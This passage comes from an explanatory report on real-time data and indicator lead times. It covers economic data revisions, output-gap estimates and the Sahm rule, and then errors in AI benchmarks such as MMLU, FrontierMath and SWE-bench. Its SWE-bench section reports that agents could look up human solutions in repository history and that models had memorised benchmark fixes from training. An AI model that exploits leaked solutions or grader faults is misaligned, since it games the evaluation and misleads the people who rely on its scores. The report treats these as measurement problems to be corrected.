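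They then rebuilt the index for 1989–2002 from the inputs available each month, once with the 1989 list of components and once with the 1996 list. For forecasts up to 1996, the two lists reduced the error by 16% and 17%. For the full period to 2002, the old list made the forecasts slightly worse, while the new one reduced the error by 12%. The new list therefore gained its advantage after The Conference Board had chosen it, so hindsight cannot explain it. This is good evidence about the 1996 change, but it covers only one reselection and a few years. The earlier lists, which Diebold and Rudebusch had in mind, could still have been fitted to the past.

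Diebold and Rudebusch's own test was not completely real-time either. Heij and colleagues note that it combined the leading index as published with fully revised figures for past industrial production. The published version of their study, *Real‐time macroeconomic forecasting with leading indicators* (2011), calls this mixture popular but unrealistic. It gave the simple equation that the index had to beat, which used only past production, better data than any forecaster had at the time. When Heij and colleagues used real-time figures for both, adding the index reduced the squared error of forecasts of industrial production by 10–15% in 1989–2009. It did not improve forecasts of The Conference Board's index of current conditions. Heij and colleagues suspected that the Board's researchers had found an improvement for that index partly because most of the researchers' equations predicted growth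 over a period that had already begun.

### A table of old tables

Diebold and Rudebusch had rebuilt the history of one index. At the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Dean Croushore and Tom Stark did the same for the main US economic statistics, so that other researchers would not each have to collect the old figures themselves. Croushore and Stark (2001), in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*, describe how they did it:

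1. They settled on one snapshot per quarter, on the 15th of February, May, August and November, beginning in November 1965. These dates match the Survey of Professional Forecasters, whose members make their forecasts in the middle of each quarter.
2. With a group of student interns, they went through old publications and typed in each series as it had appeared in print, in most cases back to 1947.
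3. They worked out when each figure had become public. The publications that described a revision did not always give its date, and where there was doubt they left the figure out until they were sure.
4. They checked for typing errors. Consumption, investment and the other components had to add up to total output, for example, and they plotted growth rates to look for implausible jumps.

The project began in 1991 and had taken eight years by the time they described it. Even then, some old figures for the money supply and bank reserves were missing, and the project's web page included a request for help finding them.

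The data set is easiest to understand as a table with reference dates down the side and vintages across the top. Here is a small piece of it, from Clements and Galvão, with US GDP in billions of dollars at an annual rate, adjusted for inflation:

| Reference quarter | May 2013 | Aug 2013 | Nov 2013 | Feb 2014 | May 2014 | Aug 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 Q1 | 13,750.1 | 15,583.9 | 15,583.9 | 15,583.9 | 15,583.9 | 15,538.4 |
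| 2013 Q2 | – | 15,648.7 | 15,679.7 | 15,679.7 | 15,679.7 | 15,606.6 |
| 2013 Q3 | – | – | 15,790.1 | 15,839.3 | 15,839.3 | 15,779.9 |
| 2013 Q4 | – | – | – | 15,965.6 | 15,942.3 | 15,916.2 |
| 2014 Q1 | – | – | – | – | 15,946.6 | 15,831.7 |
| 2014 Q2 | – | – | – | – | – | 15,985.7 |

Each column is one vintage, meaning the data a forecaster could have looked up on that date. In the May 2014 column, output rises in the first quarter of 2014 from 15,942.3 to 15,946.6, an annual rate of about 0.1%. In the August 2014 column, it falls over the same quarter from 15,916.2 to 15,831.7, an annual rate of about 2.1%. A forecaster who treated a fall in output as a warning would have seen one by 15 August, but not on 15 May.

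Each row shows the successive estimates of one figure. The estimate for the third quarter of 2013 started at 15,790.1, rose by 0.3% in the next vintage, stayed there for another quarter and then fell to 15,779.9 in the annual revision.

The diagonal, from 13,750.1 at the top left to 15,985.7 at the bottom right, contains the headline figures as first released. Growth calculated along it can be misleading. Output seems to jump by 14% in three months between the first two entries because the government had switched to the prices of a later year and begun to count research and development as investment. Growth rates should be calculated from two figures in the same column.

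Even a single column mixes figures of different quality, because statisticians have revised the old ones many times and the latest ones hardly at all. An equation fitted to such a column mostly reflects how well-revised figures relate to one another, but its forecast starts from the newest and least revised ones. The economists Kishor and Koenig, quoted by Clements and Galvão, compare this to building a cider press for apples and then feeding it oranges. In *The Use and Abuse of "Real-Time" Data in Economic Forecasting*, Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2000) compared three ways of fitting an equation to real-time data and advised against the most common one. Their preferred method gave clearly better forecasts of GDP growth.

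### What a truncated-data test leaves in

A truncated-data test uses only the last column and hides its bottom rows. A real-time test moves to a different column for each date. If $x_v(r)$ is again the value that vintage $v$ gives for reference date $r$, and $V$ is the latest vintage, then a forecast made at date $t$ uses

$$\text{truncated: } \{x_V(r) : r < t\} \qquad \text{real-time: } \{x_t(r) : r < t\}$$

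In the table above, a truncated-data test for May 2014 would use the August column but leave out the second quarter of 2014. The simulated forecaster would know in May that output had fallen in the first quarter, even though the figures actually available that month still showed it rising. The "revised index" results for the leading index came from tests like this.

Stark and Croushore measured how much the difference affects forecasts, using simple equations that predict growth or inflation from its own recent values. They first forecast each quarter many times, using the same range of past quarters but a different vintage of the data each time. A statistical rule chose how many recent quarters the equation used, so the equation could change with the data. Their forecasts of output growth for the last quarter of 1975 ranged from 4.89% to 10.68%.

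Stark and Croushore then compared the size of the errors, this time with an equation that always used the last four quarters. They explained the danger through an invented analyst called Frank Forecaster. Frank reads a paper whose model had typical errors of 4.85 percentage points for output growth and 1.90 for inflation in 1975–79. He tries a simple equation of his own on data from 1999 and gets 4.36 and 1.53. He concludes that his model is better, but later learns that the paper had used the same equation with the data available at the time. The error figures in the example are real results from their data.

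Over the whole period from 1965 to 1999, the typical error in the inflation forecasts was 1.35 points with the latest data and 1.73 with real-time data. Like Frank's figures, these two come from forecasts that had different targets as well as different input data. When Stark and Croushore held the target fixed, the latest data still gave smaller inflation errors in every sub-period.

For output, however, the typical error was about the same with the latest data (3.63 points) as with real-time data (3.61). This surprised the researchers, who had expected the latest data to give much smaller errors. Over short periods, either could be more accurate. In 1970–74, the error for forecasts one quarter ahead was 4.86 points with the latest data and 4.39 with real-time data. Perhaps the equation predicted output so poorly that revisions hardly mattered by comparison.

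Stark and Croushore think that inflation is more sensitive mainly because it is more persistent. Suppose a forecast puts a weight of $\phi_1$ on last quarter's figure and $\phi_2$ on the one before. Replacing vintage $v$ with a later vintage $w$ changes the forecast by

$$\phi_1\,[x_w(t-1) - x_v(t-1)] + \phi_2\,[x_w(t-2) - x_v(t-2)]$$

A persistent series depends heavily on its own recent values, so forecasts give those values large weights and more of each revision passes into the forecast. By this reasoning, a persistent indicator needs a real-time test more than one that varies at random, though much also depends on how large the revisions are and whether they tend to go in the same direction.

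### News and noise

A revision may correct a mistake or add information that did not exist before. In *News or Noise?*, Mankiw and Shapiro (1986) distinguished these two cases and showed how to test for them.

If revisions are noise, the first figure is the true value plus a measurement error. An unusually high first figure is probably too high, and people can predict that the statisticians will lower it. If revisions are news, the first figure is the best possible forecast of the final one. The final figure will still differ, but nobody can predict whether it will be higher or lower.

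There is a regression test for each. Let $F$ be the first figure and $L$ a much later one:

$$L - F = \alpha + \beta_{\text{news}} F + \text{error}$$

$$L - F = \alpha + \beta_{\text{noise}} L + \text{error}$$

If $\beta_{\text{news}}$ is clearly different from zero, the first figure predicts the revisions, so they are not pure news. If $\beta_{\text{noise}}$ is clearly different from zero, the revisions are related to the later figure, so they are not pure noise. A series can fail both tests, or pass both if there are too few data to decide.

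Revisions make a series less variable if they remove noise and more variable if they add news, so a further check is to compare the variability of early and final estimates. Mankiw and Shapiro did this for US gross national product, a close relative of GDP, from 1976 to 1982. The standard deviation of its real growth rate was 4.0 percentage points in the estimates made 15 days after each quarter and 4.6 in the final ones. The revisions between them had a standard deviation of 2.2. If the revisions were pure news, the variance of the final estimates would equal the variance of the early estimates plus that of the revisions, and it nearly does: $\sqrt{4.0^2 + 2.2^2} \approx 4.6$.

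Their regressions also pointed mostly to news, but they had only 28 quarters of data, and an earlier sample, starting in 1968, gave some contrary results. Revisions to the US money supply, by contrast, looked like noise. Mankiw and Shapiro suggested that the two differ because the staff who estimate national output use their judgement to adjust the figures before release, while the Federal Reserve, which controls the money supply as well as measuring it, may be reluctant to do so. Clements and Galvão report a later test of 25 US series. Revisions looked like news in nine of them and like noise in seven, and the other nine fitted neither description clearly.

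The distinction affects how people should treat an alarm. In a noisy series, the first figures swing too widely, so they pass extreme thresholds too often and some of the alarms disappear after revision. Moving each new figure part of the way back towards the value predicted without it reduces this problem. If the measurement error has the same variance as the real surprises in the series, the best estimate is halfway between the two. In a series with news revisions, the first figures swing too little, so some extreme readings appear only in the final data, and no adjustment to the first figure alone can recover them. A lead time calculated in hindsight is then likely to be too long, because the final series passes the threshold at dates when the first releases did not.

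Unpredictable revisions can still be large. Mankiw and Shapiro calculated that when the preliminary estimate showed no growth, one could be only 80% confident that the final figure would be between −2.8% and +2.8%.

### Which value should a forecast be judged against?

A real-time test specifies what the forecaster knew, but not which version of the outcome to compare the forecast with. Croushore still raised this difficulty in *Improving Forecasts in Real Time* (Croushore, 2025).

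The case for using the latest figure is that it is the best available estimate of what happened. A company that cut investment because it expected a slump cares whether sales really fell, and gains nothing if an early estimate wrongly showed that they had. Heij and colleagues chose the final vintage for this reason, as Diebold and Rudebusch had before them.

The argument for scoring forecasts against an early figure is that forecasters should not have to predict changes in accounting. Suppose someone had forecast in 1989 that US business investment would grow by 5.7% a year over the next five years. That forecast would have been exactly right according to the 1995 data but wrong by three percentage points according to the 1999 data, largely because of a new method for adding up output at changing prices. Using the first release also keeps a forecast's score from changing whenever the latest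 figure is revised.

Croushore and Stark also considered compromises. One is the value published a year after the forecast period, which includes most of the late returns. Another is the last value before the next major overhaul of the accounts, which includes as many corrections as possible without a change of definitions. They tested real-time forecasts of output growth over the following year. The typical error was 2.38 percentage points measured against the latest figures and 2.67 against those published a year later. Replacing the real-time inputs with the latest data changed either error by 0.02 or 0.03 points, so in this case the choice of target mattered about ten times as much as the choice of input data.

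The right target for measuring lead time depends on the event being predicted. Someone who wants warning of a fall in output needs the best estimate of when output fell, measured by the definition they had in mind when they set up the warning. Someone who wants to know in advance that the government will announce a fall, such as a bond trader, should use the first release.

### ALFRED

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now routinely keeps old vintages of the data it publishes. Its archive, ALFRED (Archival Federal Reserve Economic Data), is a companion to FRED, the bank's widely used database of current economic statistics.

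For each value, ALFRED stores the reference date, the day the value became current and the last day it was current. Users can therefore retrieve the data as it stood on a past date (a column of the vintage table), every value a single quarter has had (a row), or only the first releases (the diagonal), without typing in old bulletins.

Its dates are also more precise than quarterly snapshots. The Philadelphia data show only that the fall in US output in early 2014 became visible between 15 May and 15 August. The government published the first negative figure on 29 May, two weeks after the May snapshot, and an archive organised by release date records that day. For many series, however, ALFRED's vintages begin only when the St. Louis Fed started to collect them, and anyone who needs earlier ones has to go back to the printed records, as Croushore and Stark did.

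## Why the latest point in a series is the hardest to read

An archive like ALFRED lets a researcher test an indicator on the figures people had at the time. But some warnings would come late even if the first figures were perfect, because a trend or a turning point is a pattern across several data points, some of which are still in the future. When output drops below its usual path, the drop may be temporary, or the path itself may have become flatter. The figure for that quarter is the same in both cases, so researchers need figures from later quarters to tell which happened.

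### Why estimates of the output gap change

The output gap is the difference between an economy's output and its trend, as a percentage of output. Central banks watch it because a large positive gap suggests the economy is overheating. Nobody can observe the trend, so economists estimate it by fitting a smooth line to output.

Orphanides and van Norden (2001), in *The Unreliability of Output Gap Estimates in Real Time*, tested eight ways of fitting that line to US data for 1966–97, mostly using the vintages that Croushore and Stark had collected. (A journal published the study in 2002.) They calculated three estimates of the gap for each quarter:

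- Real-time: fit the line to the vintage available in that quarter and keep the gap at the last point.
- Quasi-real-time: take the latest vintage, cut it off at that quarter, fit the line and keep the last point. This is a truncated-data test.
- Final: fit the line once to the whole of the latest vintage, which for them was early 2000.

The total revision then splits into two parts:

$$\text{final} - \text{real-time} = (\text{final} - \text{quasi-real-time}) + (\text{quasi-real-time} - \text{real-time})$$

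The final and quasi-real-time estimates use the same revised figures and differ only because the final estimate also uses later observations. The real-time estimate covers the same quarters as the quasi-real-time one, so any difference between them is due to data revision.

Here are the typical sizes (root mean squares) for the four simplest methods, in percentage points:

| Method | Total revision | Due to later observations | Due to data revision | Real-time gap had the wrong sign |
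|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hodrick–Prescott filter | 1.83 | 1.60 | 0.66 | 41% of quarters |
| Straight line with a break in 1973 | 1.78 | 1.51 | 1.10 | 22% |
| Quadratic curve | 2.91 | 2.63 | 1.06 | 35% |
| Straight line | 5.12 | 4.34 | 1.44 | 49% |

(The two parts don't add up to the total because they sometimes offset each other and because root mean squares do not add.)

Even if the first figures had been perfect, the typical revision would have been only 10 to 15% smaller (third column). The revisions were also about as large as the gap itself. For the Hodrick–Prescott filter, the final gap had a standard deviation of 1.65 points, less than the typical revision.

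The Hodrick–Prescott filter fits a trend line that can bend, with a penalty for bending sharply. In the middle of the series, the line has to fit the output on both sides. At the end there is output on only one side, so the latest points have more influence on the line. The filter therefore counts part of a boom in its last months as a higher trend, and the estimated trend for those months falls once data from the slump that follows are added.

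This makes the estimates worst when a warning would be most useful. All eight methods underestimated the gap around the peaks before recessions. The filter's real-time estimates averaged 2.4 points too low in those quarters, compared with 0.3 points over the whole period.

More elaborate methods did not solve the problem. Two of the eight methods added information from inflation, and both had larger revisions than the same models without it, because they had more parameters to estimate from the same short history. One of these, the Gerlach–Smets model, is an exception to the rule that data revision matters least. Its parameters were so unstable that data revision alone typically changed its estimates by 2.05 points, nearly as much as the total revision of 2.17. Published error ranges would not always have warned users, since another model's typical revision was three times what its standard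 errors implied.

Judgement did not help much more than statistics. The Federal Reserve's staff make their own estimates of the output gap, and Orphanides and van Norden report typical revisions of 2.84 points for the 1980s and early 1990s, when the gap had a standard deviation of 2.44. A 2016 study by Edge and Rudd found that the staff's estimates had become more reliable since the mid-1990s. But *The Federal Reserve's output gap* finds a much smaller improvement once the "final" estimates include revisions made after the 2008 financial crisis, so even a "final" estimate can change many years later.

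The line with a break in 1973 had the fewest wrong signs, but it relied on knowing about the break. US growth slowed at the end of 1973, and Orphanides and van Norden assumed that an economist could have started using the break in 1977. They chose 1977 based on the debate at the time and on statistical tests of when the change became detectable. Someone looking at the series today would put the break in 1973, more than three years before a careful observer could have been confident of it.

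### Recessions that ended before anyone announced them

The US recession-dating committee has the same difficulty with turning points. A month is a peak only if activity falls substantially afterwards, so the committee has to wait. That is partly why it took a year to announce the December 2007 peak. According to NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Committee Announcement December 1, 2008* (2008), the committee chose that month only after determining that the later decline was large enough to count as a recession.

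Even after a year, the indicators conflicted. The number of jobs on company payrolls had peaked in December 2007 and fallen every month since. But GDP had dipped slightly at the end of 2007 and then risen in the next two quarters, and sales by manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers had not peaked until June 2008. An analyst who relied on GDP in the summer of 2008 could reasonably have argued that there was no recession.

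NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* explains that the committee waits long enough to avoid any doubt that a peak or trough exists and to let the standard data revisions come in. The committee's delay therefore combines the two sources that Orphanides and van Norden separated. The average wait was a little over seven months for the six peaks since 1980 and about 15 months for the six troughs. The recessions that followed the peaks of July 1990 and February 2020 had already ended when the committee announced those peaks.

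The committee can wait because its job is to keep a historical record. A government that wants to send people money early in a recession needs a faster rule, and Claudia Sahm designed hers for that purpose.

### The Sahm rule in 2008

In symbols, let $u_t$ be the unemployment rate in month $t$, in per cent, and let $\bar u_t = (u_t + u_{t-1} + u_{t-2})/3$ be its three-month average. The Sahm rule gives a signal when

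$$S_t = \bar u_t - \min_{1 \le s \le 12} \bar u_{t-s} \ge 0.50$$

Sahm proposed this in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* as a trigger for automatic payments. She used a three-month average to smooth out random monthly changes, which might otherwise set off payments outside a recession. The comparison with a recent low lets the rule adapt if the normal level of unemployment drifts over the decades.

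On 2 May 2008, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2008) reported unemployment of 5.0% for April, after 5.1% in March and 4.8% in February, which gives a three-month average of 4.97%. Sahm's calculation from the data available at the time shows the rule triggering that month, so the lowest average in the previous year must have been 4.47% or less. The signal arrived about four months after the recession began and seven months before the committee's announcement.

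Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, applied the same threshold to the data available in September 2024. This table compares their signal months with Sahm's:

| First month of recession | Signal in the data of the day | Signal in the 2024 data |
|---|---|---|
| December 1973 | March 1974 | June 1974 |
| February 1980 | April 1980 | February 1980 |
| August 1981 | November 1981 | November 1981 |
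| August 1990 | November 1990 | October 1990 |
| April 2001 | June 2001 | June 2001 |
| January 2008 | April 2008 | February 2008 |

In three of the six recessions, the later data put the signal one or two months too early. In 1974 they put it three months too late, so the later data can also understate how much warning people had. These differences come not only from revision but also from the method Michaillat and Saez used. They worked with unrounded unemployment rates and dated a signal one month earlier if the previous month's reading was closer to the threshold.

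### The Sahm rule in 2024

The rule's reading rose from 0.30 in March 2024 to 0.43 in June. The rates first published for May, June and July were 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%. Their average of 4.13% was 0.53 points above the previous year's low of 3.60%, and this reading triggered the rule on 2 August.

The later revision of the July rate brought this down to 0.50, but the signal was already uncertain when it was first published. The official rates are rounded to a tenth of a point, so each three-month average can be off by up to 0.05, and the difference between two of them by up to 0.1. Michaillat and Saez calculated a reading of 0.49 from unrounded figures, which would have meant no signal in July. Their reading for August was 0.54, so waiting a month would have removed the doubt about whether the threshold had been reached.

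It would not have shown whether a recession had begun. The Congressional Research Service noted that month that output was still growing, layoffs were low, and about a third of the rise in unemployment came from people entering or re-entering the labour force. Michaillat and Saez put the probability of a recession at 48%.

Unemployment then fell to 4.1% in September and October. The real-time reading fell to 0.43 by October 2024 and 0.27 by February 2025. When NBER updated its list of turning points in October 2025, the latest peak was still February 2020. The update came 15 months after July 2024, and the committee has never taken more than 12 months to announce a peak, so the alarm was almost certainly false.

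In August 2024, though, the figures looked much like those of May 2008. Both readings were at or just over the threshold, after unemployment had risen by about half a percentage point. The difference was that unemployment kept rising in 2008, and even a perfectly accurate figure for July 2024 could not have shown whether it would do so again.

### Fewer false alarms or an earlier warning

A lower threshold would make the Sahm rule faster, but Michaillat and Saez note that the indicator reached 0.5 in June 2003, when there was no recession. They tried to reduce this trade-off between speed and false alarms by adding job vacancies, which usually fall as unemployment starts to rise. Their indicator is the smaller of the rise in unemployment and the fall in vacancies. Since random blips in the two series seldom coincide, they could lower the threshold to 0.3 without creating false alarms in 1960–2022.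 The average delay fell from 2.1 months to 0.8.

They had chosen 0.3 because it was the lowest threshold with no false alarms in those years, so the clean record for the same years proves little. More impressively, the rule also identified every recession back to 1929, while the Sahm rule breaks down before 1960. But the new rule also signalled a recession in spring 2024, a few months before Sahm's did. The 48% probability came from the same method. Their August reading of 0.54 lies 48% of the way from 0.3 to 0.8, the highest threshold that would have caught every recession since 1960. This is a reasonable way to express doubt, but it does not mean that recessions followed 48% of such readings.

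Counting the alerts can also be difficult. OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) found that in some countries the Sahm indicator hovers around its threshold and gives several alerts in one recession. It therefore counts only the first alert after at least six months without any. Lead time can be months longer when measured from the first alert than from the last, so a researcher should also choose this rule before looking at the results.

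The same trade-off applies to a change of slope, which is more relevant for a series that keeps rising. Suppose an index rises by $b = 1$ point a month, individual readings scatter around that line with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 5$, and readings are never revised. After some month, the slope doubles to 2.

One month after the change, the new line is just one point above the old one, which is far too little to notice. After $n$ months it is $n$ points above. If an observer knows the old line exactly and knows which month to test, the evidence for the extra slope, measured in standard errors, will on average be

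$$z_n = \frac{b}{\sigma}\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + n^2} \approx \frac{b}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{n^3}{3}}$$

Now suppose the observer sounds the alarm when the estimated extra slope is at least $c$ standard errors above zero. For a 90% chance of an alarm, $z_n$ has to be about $c + 1.28$, which gives

$$n \approx \left[\,3\left(\frac{\sigma}{b}\right)^2 (c + 1.28)^2\right]^{1/3}$$

With $c = 2$, the observer needs about nine later points. If the slope had not changed, a single test would give a false alarm 2.3% of the time. With $c = 3$, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.1%, but the observer needs 11 points. In this example, waiting two more months removes most of the false alarms, which is worthwhile unless the delay matters more.

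Real observers need longer. They have to estimate the old slope, and if they have only as many points before the change as after it, they need roughly twice as many points after it, about 18 or 22. They also don't know which month to test, and they test again whenever a new reading arrives. Each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm, so they need a higher $c$ to keep the same overall false-alarm rate.

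Once the observer has enough points, the fitted line places the breakpoint close to the month when the slope changed. A chart drawn at that stage makes the acceleration look as if it had been visible nine months or more before anyone could have detected it. Fitted breakpoints in AI data, such as the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index, also date a change to before it could be detected.

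### Where AI differs from the economy

The arithmetic works for any noisy series, but AI data fit its assumptions less well than unemployment data do. Unemployment figures normally come out every month, whether they are good or bad. AI companies choose when to release a model, and a series of record scores gets a new point only when a model sets a record.

METR's time-horizon estimates show how much the spacing between models matters. The 95% interval around its 12-hour estimate of early 2026 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 doublings. If every model had an error of that size and the doubling time fell from seven months to three and a half, the formula with $c = 2$ would give about 11 months to detect the change with one new model a month. With one every two months, it would give seven models, or 14 months. These figures are rough because that interval was unusually wide,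 and because METR tests its models on many of the same tasks, so their errors are partly shared and can cancel out when one model is compared with another.

AI researchers also replace a benchmark once models approach full marks, whereas the US government has measured unemployment in much the same way for decades. If a series combines the old and new benchmarks and its slope changes around the time of the switch, it may be hard to tell whether the models or the tests caused the change.

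There are also too few events to learn from. Sahm and her critics could check a threshold against nine recessions since 1960, and it still gave a false alarm in 2024. An event like the automation of AI research has happened at most once. With only one event, any series that rose beforehand has a perfect record, and most AI series have been rising all along.

AI has no equivalent of the recession-dating committee either. The committee is slow, but it publishes its reasons and the date of each announcement, and it does not choose turning points to make anyone's indicator look good. In AI, whoever measures a lead time usually has to date the event as well, often after seeing how the indicator moved.

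## Benchmark scores corrected after publication

An AI benchmark score may change years after publication because someone finds wrong answers in the key, because the grading program rejects good work or accepts bad work, or because another group runs the model under different conditions. These corrections follow no timetable, unlike the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revisions to unemployment data, so users don't know when to expect them. A correction may show that a model was better or worse than its original score indicated.

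### Wrong answers in the key

MMLU, the multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, was for years a standard measure of language models. In June 2024 Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, reported what 14 experts had found when they checked 100 questions from each subject. Some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct. Others had two right answers, none at all, or too little context for anyone to answer them. The researchers estimated that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors. (Among the checked questions the share was over 9%, because that sample gave every subject the same weight.)

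Virology had the highest error rate, at 57% of the checked questions. The AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 60% on the virology questions overall and 91% on those without errors. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 57% to 93%, and from 16th place to joint first.

Corrected figures need checking too. In the same comparison, GPT-4's score on Human Sexuality fell from 91% to 43%. Dropping faulty questions could cause a fall this large only if more than four-fifths of the questions were faulty, so the two scores probably come from runs that differed in some other way.

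The effect of a faulty key is easy to calculate. Let $e$ be the share of questions with a wrong key, $a$ the model's accuracy on sound questions, and $g$ how often its answer happens to match a wrong key. The observed score is

$$s = (1-e)\,a + e\,g$$

Suppose 6.5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong, and a model gets 95% of the questions with correct keys right and matches a wrong key 10% of the time. Its score is $0.935 \times 0.95 + 0.065 \times 0.10$, or about 89.5%, just below a warning threshold of 90%. The model would need 95.6% accuracy on the questions with correct keys to reach the threshold, and even with perfect accuracy on them it would score only about 94%.

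The gap between true accuracy and the score is $a - s = e(a - g)$. Wrong keys therefore lower a strong model's score the most and hardly affect a model that is mostly guessing.

But the example is sensitive to $g$. If the model matched wrong keys more than about 18% of the time, it would reach 90% after all. A model that knows the subject should seldom agree with a plainly wrong key. However, many of the questions Gema and colleagues counted as faulty are only unclear, and the marked answer may still be the natural choice. Claude's two Virology scores imply a $g$ of about 37%, if the runs were comparable.

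Memorising the test also raises $g$. In Professional Law and Formal Logic, some models did at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones, and Gema and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the answers in training. If $g$ is higher than $a$, wrong answer keys make a model look better than it is.

People are still finding errors in MMLU. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a study that Liang Yue and Eric Vance released on 1 December 2026. They gave 5,406 of the questions to 12 models and found 69 on which all 12 gave the same answer but the key differed. The key was wrong in at least 63 of them. The 2024 experts had already caught 34 of those errors, and the other 29 were new. Agreement among models is a poor way to detect errors by itself, since it missed 51 of 85 wrong keys that the experts had corrected.

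Harder tests can have more errors because fewer people can check them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of very difficult academic questions in January 2025. That July, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit of the test's text-only chemistry and biology questions. As quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, the audit found that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the answers. The test's makers then ran their own check and put the rate at 18%, or 25% if disagreements between experts were counted differently.

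The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

These are error rates for questions rather than corrected model scores, but the formula gives a rough idea of their effect on scores. A model that answered 20% of the sound questions correctly and never gave the wrong answer listed in a faulty key would have scored 16% if the makers' error rate of 18% is correct, or 14% if FutureHouse's 29% is. That difference is too small to matter for most purposes. A perfect model would have scored 82% or 71%, a difference that matters a great deal to someone who set a threshold of 80%.

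### FrontierMath before and after June 2026

The largest correction of 2026 concerned FrontierMath, the set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's estimate of how many problems were faulty changed several times:

| Date of estimate | Share of problems thought faulty | Score of a perfect model that never matched a wrong key |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | about 5% | 95% |
| October 2025 | 10%, as a cautious assumption | 90% |
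| 11 May 2026 | about a third | 67% |
| 12 June 2026 | 42% | 58% |

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) reports the first figure, which comes from a second review of a random sample of problems. The May figure comes from a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, which announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors and that corrected scores would follow after human checks.

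On 12 June Epoch AI released the second version of FrontierMath, which corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, according to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that day that scores rose across the board but the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3, the main set of problems.

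The correction also affects the interpretation of an earlier analysis. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* pooled 127 runs of various models. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, or 57%. The analysis estimated that the models then available would solve less than 70% of the problems however many times they tried. As a check, it drew ten problems that no run had solved and gave OpenAI's GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. GPT-5 solved none of them.

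That left 125 problems unsolved. Eight months later, Epoch AI corrected or removed 128 problems in the same tiers. The two groups are unlikely to match exactly, because a model can sometimes match an incorrect answer key, but errors in the test, rather than limits of the models, probably explain a good part of the unsolved problems. More attempts would not have revealed this, since a correct answer to a faulty problem is marked wrong every time.

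Epoch AI ran some older models on FrontierMath v2, the corrected version of the benchmark, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A chart that plots these scores by model release date will therefore show v2 scores at dates before v2 existed. Indexes that combine many benchmarks can inherit the same problem.

The correction also complicates Benjamin Todd's forecast comparison, which gives the best FrontierMath score as 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A score of 94% would have been almost impossible on the original problems. If the 40% comes from the original version, it could correspond to nearly 70% on problems without errors, and much of the jump would then come from the correction rather than from progress.

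### SWE-bench: bad tests and leaked solutions

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether AI can fix real software faults. The model gets a description of a fault in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before a programmer fixed the fault. The model then writes a change, which counts as a fix if it passes a set of tests the model cannot see.

The tests in SWE-bench came from the programmers' own fixes, and some of them reject correct alternatives. On 13 August 2024, OpenAI released a cleaner set, described in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). It contains 500 of the 1,699 tasks that software engineers had reviewed, with three engineers on each task. GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new set, up from 16% on the original benchmark. The original score understated what the model could do, though some of the rise may have come from removing hard tasks along with the faulty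 ones.

Another flaw made scores too high. Software projects keep a history of every change to their code. The copies that agents worked in could include changes made after the bug was reported, so an agent could look up the human solution. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the remedy, which is to delete all later history and cut off network access before the model starts. The only way to tell which agents looked up solutions in past runs is to read their logs or run the tasks again.

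In February 2026 OpenAI abandoned the Verified set as well. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In one task, the hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.

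OpenAI also found that models had learned some of the solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors thought almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required an option that the task description did not mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to this option, which was added in a later release of the software. Models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce details of certain fixes.

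The two faults push scores in opposite directions, so the true scores are hard to determine. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and did not publish a corrected series.

The audit matters for forecasts too. The 59.4% applies only to the hard tasks that OpenAI selected, but it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole set. A model that solved everything else and failed all of these would score 83.6%. *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by mid-2025, and respondents to another survey had predicted 88% by the end of that year. Both forecasts were above what a very capable model could expect to score without help from leaked solutions. They might still have been too optimistic about AI, but the missed numbers are weaker evidence of that than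 they look. (Epoch AI had put the error rate lower, at 5–10%, which would leave room for either score.)

OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which it said was imperfect but seemed less contaminated. Less than five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken.

Grading faults are common in tests of AI agents. A July 2025 study by Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues, quoted in *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, found that τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, counted empty responses as successes. Two faults in τ-bench inflated performance by 38% and 40%. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, websites had changed since its makers wrote the grading code, and scores on one group of tasks were 28% too low.

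### One model, two scores

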